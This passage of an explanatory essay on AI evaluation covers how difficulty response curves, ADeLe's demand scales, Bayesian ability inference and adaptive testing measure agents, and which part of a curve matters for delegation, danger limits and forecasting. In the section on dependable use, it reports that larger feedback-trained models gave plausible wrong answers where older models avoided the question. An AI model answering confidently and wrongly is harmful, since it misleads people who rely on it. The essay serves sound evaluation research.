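| Knowledge 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Knowledge 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

We can get an ordinary response curve from the grid by defining a task's overall difficulty as the higher of its two levels and putting the same number of tasks in each cell. Level 1 then has one cell, level 2 has three and level 3 has five, with average success rates of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. An agent with the opposite strengths, whose grid has the rows and columns swapped, has the same curve. Equal areas can hide whether an agent is stronger on easy or hard tasks, but here even the full curve doesn't show how the two agents differ.

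The mix of tasks can also change the shape of the curve. If every level 2 task needs level 2 knowledge and simple reasoning, and every level 3 task needs level 3 reasoning and little knowledge, the first agent's curve is 1.0, 0.5 and 0.9.

Grids need a lot of tasks. If 16,108 tasks were spread evenly over six levels of one demand, each level would have about 2,700, and a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of two percentage points. The margin would rise to five points with two demands (36 cells), 11 with three and 28 with four. METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks would put about six in each cell of a six-by-six grid. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use 19 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They point out that covering every combination of levels would take at least 6^19 tasks, or over 600 trillion, and they draw one curve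 per demand instead.

### How ADeLe works

The method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), appeared in *Nature* in 2026. A forum post by one of the co-authors, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, describes AI systems that could handle advanced mathematics but sometimes struggled with a long game such as Pokémon. ADeLe should help explain this kind of puzzle.

ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A nineteenth scale gives the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% with four options.

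Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can meet a demand of level 2, one in 100 a demand of level 3, and one in 10,000 a demand of level 5. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. The rule doesn't always fit the examples. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known test of social understanding might be level 4 for modelling other minds. In it, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. By the rule, only one person in 1,000 could answer correctly, but most children can by about age five.

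OpenAI's GPT-4o used each rubric to give every question a whole-number level. The battery has 16,108 questions from 63 question sets (which Zhou and colleagues call tasks) in 20 benchmarks. The sets include law exams, olympiad mathematics, chemistry and medical calculations.

To draw the curve for one demand, the researchers try to limit the effect of the others. At level 2 of a demand, they keep only questions that score 2 on it and no more than 2 on any other. For example, one medical question scores 2 for identifying relevant information, but it doesn't count towards that curve because it needs level 5 knowledge of applied science.

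Zhou and colleagues then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level. The agent's ability score is the level at which this curve passes 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on 3,785 questions, of which it got 62% right. They note that if the battery contained 500 copies of each level 5 question, this accuracy would fall below 40% but the curve and the ability score would not change.

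The slices don't hold the other demands constant, however. At level 1 every other demand is at most 1, while at level 5 the others can be as high as 5, so an agent may fail the harder questions because of another demand. For example, when tasks need little knowledge, the invented agent in the grid has success rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 at the three levels of reasoning. The slicing rule would mix in tasks that need more knowledge and give 1.0, 0.65 and 0.43, so the agent would seem to have trouble with reasoning.

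Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that the slices depend on how demands correlate within the battery. Most of the correlations are low or moderate, but two are above 0.8, both involving abstraction and learning new concepts. The copying example is a favourable case because copying a question leaves its other demands unchanged. Adding new level 5 questions with different other demands could change the ability score.

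### What the profiles showed

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, all from early 2025 or before. Six were from OpenAI, five were Llama models, and four were small distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger reasoning model R1. Accuracy on the whole battery ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for its reasoning model o1.

The models' knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models, including the small distilled ones, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information. They also seemed better at modelling other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this. Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the second largest on most demands.

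Models that differ in these ways can still have nearly equal totals. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters answered 69.8% of the questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost 30 times as large, answered 68.3%. The general pattern suggests that more of the small model's total comes from reasoning and more of the large model's from knowledge. The two totals would therefore be of little help to a buyer choosing a model to answer factual questions.

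High ability scores are less certain than low ones. The best models still answered many level 5 questions correctly, and the battery has no harder questions. To make the fitted curves fall, the researchers assumed that every model would fail every question at an imaginary level 20, and they gave this assumed point half the total weight in the fit. Scores above 5 are therefore extrapolations, and so are the differences between them.

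The rubrics can also help explain a drop in performance between two tests. RIMO, a benchmark of olympiad problems discussed in the supplement, has one part that asks for numbers and another that asks for proofs. Its makers attributed the models' lower performance on the proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. According to Zhou and colleagues, the proofs require only moderately more reasoning, while the increase in verbal expression is clearer. The two parts are also graded differently. Plotting difficulty on a single axis would hide these differences and make the proofs look like harder mathematics.

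### Predicting success on unseen questions

If the demand levels capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with two programs that use the question's wording. One was a random forest given averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned on the full text. In the supplement, they added a one-axis baseline, in which GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

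The table uses the same measure as Ge and colleagues' predictions for coding agents. On this measure, 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | 19 scales | One difficulty rating | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From familiar question sets | 0.839 | 0.729 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
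| From new question sets | 0.810 | 0.704 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

(The supplement seems to have swapped the captions for the one-rating results in the last two rows, but the ADeLe scores that it quotes beside them show which is which.)

On familiar question sets, the fine-tuned model does as well as the 19 scales, but the scales carry over better to new material, as one would hope if they measure something general. The single rating carries over better still. It loses only 0.03 between the first row and the last, while the scales lose 0.09, so the scales' lead over it falls from 0.11 to 0.05. For two of the distilled DeepSeek models, the single rating did slightly better than the scales on new benchmarks. Overall, though, the scales predicted success rates on new benchmarks more accurately, with an average error of about four percentage points,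 compared with nine for the single rating and about 12 for the programs that used the wording.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be the score of 0.88 for GPT-4o in the comparison on familiar question sets, but that score isn't the percentage of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the score was 0.83.

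These results don't test the ability profiles, because the random forest uses only the demands and the model's past results. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues predicted success directly from the profile. For each demand, they put the gap between the model's ability and the question's level into the logistic formula, then took a kind of average of the 18 outputs and the chance of guessing correctly. The best version scored 0.757, only a little above the single rating's 0.729.

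The averaging may be part of the problem. If 18 of the 19 numbers are 0.95 and the last is 0.01, this version predicts an 82% chance of success, but a model that almost entirely lacks an ability the question requires should nearly always fail.

### Inferring abilities from patterns of success

Another method multiplies the chances instead of averaging them, so one missing ability is enough to cause failure. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) begins with an agent that has to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent needs to understand that the reward still exists, remember where it is and find a way there. If it fails, we can't tell from that failure alone which of these went wrong. But if it does well on other tasks with difficult routes and on tasks that test memory, it probably doesn't understand that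 hidden objects still exist.

They applied this reasoning to 68 programs from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena, in tests like those used in research on animal cognition. They chose 69 simple tasks that differed in the size of the reward, its distance, and whether it was to the left, to the right, in front of or behind the agent. Their model of success is roughly

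P(success) = P(navigates there) × P(sees the reward)

with an allowance for random noise. Each factor is a logistic function of an ability minus a demand. For vision, the demand is how small the reward is. For navigation, it is how far away the reward is and whether it is behind the agent, with an adjustment for any habit of turning left or right.

The Bayesian part uses the agent's results to estimate each ability, with a margin of uncertainty. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each ability and gives more weight to those that would make the agent's successes and failures likely. For example, an agent that reaches large, distant rewards but misses small ones nearby probably has poor vision, since poor navigation would produce the opposite pattern. Like ADeLe, the method needs results from only one agent, whereas item response theory needs results from a whole population.

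Across the 68 agents, those that were better at navigation tended to be better at vision too. The weakest agent shown solved 4% of the tasks and was near zero on both abilities, while the strongest solved 99% and was near the maximum on both. Some agents in the middle of the range were noticeably better at one than the other. Burden and colleagues report that systems with similar overall performance can have very different abilities and biases.

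The data also provide the least information about separate abilities at the extremes. An agent that fails almost everything may lack only one of the two abilities, because the product is small if either factor is small. An agent that solves almost everything has abilities beyond what the tasks can measure. The results also depend on which abilities the researchers include and how they relate those abilities to success. If an agent fails for a reason they left out, the model has to attribute the failure to noise or to the wrong ability. Researchers have to design such a model for each new kind of test, which makes the method hard to use on a battery as varied as ADeLe's.

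### Can a language model score the demands?

The distance to a reward is easy to measure, whereas ADeLe's levels are judgements by a language model, GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test. To check these levels, five of the researchers scored 50 questions for each rubric, with three people per question, and then agreed on a level for each question. Agreement was measured on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is the usual standard for good agreement. The researchers averaged 0.83 with one another before their discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with the levels they settled on.

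The choice of scorer made little difference as long as it was a strong model. Predictions for new benchmarks scored 0.739 with DeepSeek-V3's levels and 0.747 with GPT-4o's. A much smaller Llama model agreed less with the people (0.74), and predictions made with its levels scored 0.714.

Some errors are large. The human raters settled on 0 for how much knowledge of applied science a question about the results of fertilisation needs, while GPT-4o gave it 4. GPT-4o may have counted biology as an applied science, correctly rating the question as needing knowledge but putting that knowledge in the wrong category. This kind of mistake would matter little for a single difficulty score but would distort a profile.

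Agreement also doesn't show that the levels have their intended meaning. The human scorers were on the team that developed the method, and they used the same rubrics as GPT-4o. Nobody gave the questions to large samples of people to check whether one in 100 can answer those at level 3. The errors may also spread, because other researchers have begun to reuse the rubrics. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the propensities of AI systems, also uses a language model to assign the levels.

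### When one axis is enough

One difficulty axis is enough when the tasks differ only in degree, as with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of different sizes. It can also be enough for a varied test if the mix of demands at each level is the same as in the work the agent will do. The curve then predicts the agent's average success at each level, though it doesn't show why the agent fails. For a rough forecast on unfamiliar material, GPT-4o's single rating provides most of the predictive value of the 19 scales with much less work.

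An examiner can often find out with little effort whether a second axis is necessary, by sorting the tasks at each difficulty level by kind and comparing the agent's success rates across kinds. If the rates are similar, a grid would add little. If they differ widely, the examiner should at least report a separate curve for each kind, because the combined curve could shift whenever the mix of tasks does.

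Adding axes doesn't require using all 18 demands. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the five most informative demands and the guessing scale, the predictions for new benchmarks scored 0.742, almost the same as with all 19 scales. But the most useful demands varied between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most informative scale for the Llama models but wasn't in the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models, so a short list that suits one family may miss what causes another to fail.

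## Which range of difficulty matters for which purpose

Evaluators must decide which part of a response curve to use, and Hernández-Orallo leaves that choice to their interests. The best part to use differs between five common purposes: telling agents apart, delegating work safely, limiting danger, forecasting and dividing work. The choice matters a lot when comparing agents A and B from the earlier example. Both average 0.50, but A's success rates over the five levels are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0, while B's are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4.

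### Telling agents apart

A benchmark that ranks agents needs tasks that some of them pass and others fail. In the Rasch model, a simple formula gives the amount that one result adds to an examiner's knowledge of an agent's ability. If the agent solves the task with probability p,

information = p(1 − p)

When ability rises by a small amount, the probability of success, p, rises by p(1 − p) times that amount, so success rates respond most to ability when p is one half. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in a result as the square of the response to ability divided by the variance, which equals p(1 − p).

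A task provides 0.25 units of information about an agent's ability when the agent has a 50% chance of success, 0.09 when the chance is 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. One task at 50% provides about as much information as 25 tasks that the agent almost always solves, or 25 that it almost never solves. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3, on a scale where one more unit of ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, takes about 44 tasks at a success rate of 50%, 123 at 90%, or more than 1,100 at 99%.

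Adaptive tests save time by matching tasks to the test-taker. A computer starts with a task of middling difficulty, re-estimates the test-taker's ability after each answer, and chooses the remaining task that is most informative at that estimate. In the Rasch model, this is the task whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. The test stops when the standard error of the estimate is small enough. Two people can take quite different questions and still get comparable scores, because all the difficulties are on one scale. Adaptive testing also saves money with AI agents, since one run through a large coding benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars.

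The method works well if all agents' curves have the same slope, but A and B's don't. For example, a simple adaptive test might start at level 3, move up a level after each success and down a level after each failure, and repeat the level when there is no higher or lower one. Over a long test, the average level of the tasks would be 3.03 for A and 3.00 for B. If the examiner uses these averages as ability scores, the two agents almost tie again. The full record would show the difference, because A spends 98% of the test at levels 2 to 4 and B only 71%.

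Level 3, where both agents' success rates are closest to 50%, is the worst level for comparing them. Their success rates there differ by only 0.1, so detecting the difference takes over 30 times as many tasks as at level 1, 4 or 5. The formula gives the best tasks for measuring an agent's overall ability when the slope is already known. A researcher looking for a point where the curves cross has to spread the tasks over the whole range.

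Tasks in the middle of the curve are the most useful for ranking agents whose curves have similar shapes, but benchmarks often have few of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons moved through the range from one to four hours in 2025, and that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks in that range. With 14 tasks, solving one more raises the success rate by seven percentage points, and the 95% margin of error around a rate of 50% is 26 points. METR's horizons are less erratic than these success rates because the fitted curve also uses shorter and longer tasks. But the curve's assumed shape then makes up for the missing tasks, so the horizon's accuracy depends on that assumption.

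### Dependable use

Someone who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it needs the easy end of the curve. Suppose each success gains 1 unit and each failure costs 9. The expected gain from one task is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

If a failure loses nine times as much as a success gains, delegating a task has positive expected value only if the probability of success, p, is above 90%. In general, if a failure loses c times as much as a success gains, p must be above c/(1 + c).

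A gains 1 unit per task at level 1 and breaks even at level 2, where its success rate is 0.9. B loses 3 units per task even at the easiest level. The table gives each agent's gain per task at each level, assuming the owner delegates only where the expected gain is positive.

| Cost of a failure | Delegate above | Gain from A | Gain from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
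| 3 | 75% | 1.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.0 | 0 |

If each failure loses 9 units, an owner who delegated every task would lose an average of 4 units per task with either agent, because their average performance is equal. But if the owner can tell easy tasks from hard ones, A is worth more whenever failures cause any loss, because its failures are concentrated at difficulty levels the owner can avoid.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) is the best-known study of whether language models have such a safe range. Its first author, Lexin Zhou, later led the work on ADeLe. The study compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. It measured difficulty by features that make questions hard for people, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum.

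Larger models trained with human feedback were right more often, and they did better on questions that people find easy. But there was no range of easy questions in which they made no mistakes, or in which people could reliably spot their mistakes. They also tended to give a plausible wrong answer where older models had avoided the question. This can make a model less reliable even as its accuracy rises, because a plausible wrong answer usually does more harm than no answer. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date.

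More recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants, starting each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that people could solve the starting question without special knowledge and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

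Of the 18 models in the test, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they failed because they were inconsistent rather than because they completely lacked the ability.

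By the nine-to-one rule, these models are dependable enough to answer a single question of this kind, but they may not be for a job that needs many right answers in a row. Even if each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be 89%, and of ten in a row 74%.

These rates probably overstate how often the models fail at ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused failures. The questions are also easy for people, but not necessarily for models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. The safe range may extend further for someone who works only with text.

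A 99% success horizon would be more useful than a 50% one to people who need dependable agents, but METR doesn't publish one. METR explains that measuring it would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them. The results would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 unrelated tasks in a row, so even a perfect record on 300 tasks is barely enough to establish a 99% success rate.

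The 99% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is sensitive to how short tasks are scored. Extending METR's fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR also fitted a curve after counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, and extending that one gives about five and a half minutes, 16 times as long. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if that is right, a buyer would still not know whether the agent is dependable on tasks of up to 20 seconds or up to five minutes.

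### Limits on dangerous capability

A developer or regulator who wants to know whether an agent could cause serious harm has to look at the hard end of the curve. Breaking into a well-defended computer system is difficult, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. B succeeds on 40% of tasks at levels 4 and 5. If every try at a task has a 40% chance, the chance of at least one success in five tries is

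1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

A cannot succeed at these difficulty levels, however many times it tries. An evaluator worried about misuse should therefore be much more worried about B, even though B is too unreliable to be trusted with easy work.

The 92% figure assumes that success varies between tries on the same task. If B always solves the same 40% of hard tasks and never solves the others, five tries are no better than one. METR's results for GPT-5 fell between these extremes, so an evaluator has to run each task several times and report how many tasks the agent solves at least once.

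A measured success rate of zero is weak evidence of safety when it comes from few attempts. An agent with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, yet given five tries at a task, it would succeed at least once 76% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. At the other end of the curve, showing 99% reliability takes about 300 attempts, all of them successes, because it requires ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more.

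Setting an upper bound on an agent's capability also requires tasks that the agent cannot do, and evaluators have begun to run out of them. In June, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of which involved research and development. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not set an upper bound with these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard ones.

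METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on leading AI projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on how the model failed. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and in a more open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR also used past trends and a little information from Anthropic. This seems a reasonable way to reach a provisional view, but a judgement of this kind doesn't establish a limit on the model's curve.

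METR (2026) relied on similar evidence when it tested the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2. In observations published in November, it considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. The main evidence was a strong result on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

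How an evaluator runs the agent matters more here than for most other purposes. An attacker may have better tools, more computing power and more patience than the evaluator. If the evaluator tests a model with a basic scaffold and a short time limit, its curve can therefore fall to zero at a difficulty where the same model could succeed if an attacker ran it.

### Forecasting

Forecasters need the difficulty levels just above those an agent can manage today, where its first partial successes appear. Tasks that it always solves can't show further progress, and tasks that it never solves don't show how close it is to solving them. If the curve's slope stays the same, forecasters can use these partial successes to estimate when the agent will reach a success rate of 50% or 80%.

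The same improvement would raise B's average much more than A's. Suppose both agents' odds of success rise by a factor of 2.7 at every level, which is the effect of adding 1 to ability in the Rasch model. B's success rates become 0.80, 0.80, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.64, and its average rises from 0.50 to 0.72. A's average rises only to 0.55, because it has little left to gain at the easy levels and multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. A may have a small chance of success even where its measured rate is zero, so a forecaster can't tell from the curve whether A will soon start to solve tasks at level 4.

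AI agents have quickly gone from rarely solving long tasks to often solving them. *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* reports that in March 2025 the best models solved almost all tasks that take people under four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that take over about four hours. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about half of METR's four- to 16-hour tasks. A forecaster who took a success rate under 10% to mean that frequent success was far off would have been badly wrong.

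OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates of this kind for the company's own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the figures, which are estimates of how often agents complete, without human help, a task assigned by a researcher.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
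| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

Both rates rose by about the same number of percentage points, but the odds grew faster for the longer tasks. The forecast depends on which kind of growth continues, and two measurements aren't enough to tell. If the longer tasks gain another 22 points in the next seven months, agents will complete 57% of them in May 2027. If the odds grow by another factor of 3.6, agents will complete 66%.

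OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. The success rate would rise without any change in the models if researchers learned which four-hour tasks suit the agents, but it would understate the models' progress if researchers started handing over harder tasks of the same length. A forecaster would need a fixed set of tasks to separate these effects.

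The kind of task also makes a large difference. OpenAI put its agents' success from August to mid-October at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A forecast for "research tasks" in general therefore depends on the future mix of these tasks.

Forecasts from benchmark tasks can be too optimistic about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's figures with METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a success rate of 80%, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as those from similar data at Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because the comparison depends on several conversions and on the changing mix of delegated tasks.

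One would still expect a large gap, because METR describes its own tasks as self-contained, with clear success criteria, and much "cleaner" than most paid work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. Progress might also differ, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

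Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty between METR's two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A forecaster who extrapolates from how fast horizons grew across that range would therefore overestimate later growth, even on METR's own tasks.

### Dividing work between agents

Someone who can use both agents can send tasks at levels 1 to 3 to A and tasks at levels 4 and 5 to B. The success rates are then 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.66, compared with 0.50 for either agent alone. Splitting the tasks helps only because the curves cross. If one agent did at least as well as the other at every level, sending it every task would work just as well.

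Sending each task to the better agent requires knowing the task's difficulty beforehand. If the person or program assigning tasks picks the better agent only 80% of the time at each level, the average falls to about 0.60. If it picks at random, the average is back to 0.50. Sending a level 3 task to B loses 0.1, while sending a level 4 task to A loses 0.4. So if a task could belong to either level, B is the better choice whenever the chance that it belongs to level 4 is more than 20%.

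Ge and colleagues found that predictions of difficulty for coding tasks are useful but imperfect. These predictions are usually worse when they rely only on the problem statement. The type of task can be a better guide than its difficulty. OpenAI's researchers could use the gap between 79% and 25% to decide which jobs to keep for themselves without estimating how hard each one is. A change in what they delegate makes forecasting harder, but it may be a sensible way to divide the work.

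If success is easy to check and failures do no harm, the owner doesn't need to predict difficulty and can have A attempt every task and B attempt those that A fails. If their results are independent within each level, together they solve 1.0, 0.96, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 of the tasks at the five levels, an average of 0.71. Each task needs 1.5 attempts on average. If both agents tend to fail the same tasks, the average is lower, but it can't fall below 0.66, because at every level the pair solves at least as many tasks as the better agent alone.

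This method suits a program that has to pass a good set of tests, but not medical advice, where checking an answer may be as hard as producing it and a wrong answer may do damage before anyone notices. For medical advice, the owner needs a reliable estimate of difficulty and should keep any task for which neither agent is dependable enough. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, B would get no work, despite its advantage at the hard levels.

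### What to report with a curve

A published curve should let readers with different purposes do these calculations for themselves. They need to know how many tasks there are at each level, because the total number says little about any one part of the curve. Suppose A and B each attempt ten unrelated tasks per level, once each, and their results match their true success rates exactly. These are the 95% intervals:

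| Level | A solves | Interval for A | B solves | Interval for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |

The intervals overlap at every level, which doesn't prove that the two agents are equally good. But a cautious owner would not rely on A for easy tasks based on these results, since its true success rate at level 1 could be as low as 69%. With 40 tasks per level and the same success rates, the interval for A at level 1 would run from 91% to 100%, and the two agents' intervals would overlap only at level 3.

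Readers also need to know how a total is weighted. The Rundown AI describes an index on which Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time, so one eight-hour task counts as much as 480 one-minute tasks. This weighting is sensible for measuring how much labour an AI system could take over, but it means the 26% is not a share of the number of tasks.

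The stated uncertainty should cover errors in the difficulty scale as well as chance results. ErnestScribbler calculated that if all of METR's human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be about five hours or 28. An interval that reflects only which tasks are in the suite does not include this error.

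Finally, readers need to know the range of difficulty that the test covered and the agent's success rate at both ends. If an agent fails some of the easiest tasks, the test includes no level at which it is dependable. If it still solves 40% of the hardest tasks, as B does, the test does not reach the limit of the agent's ability, and the area under its curve is only a minimum.
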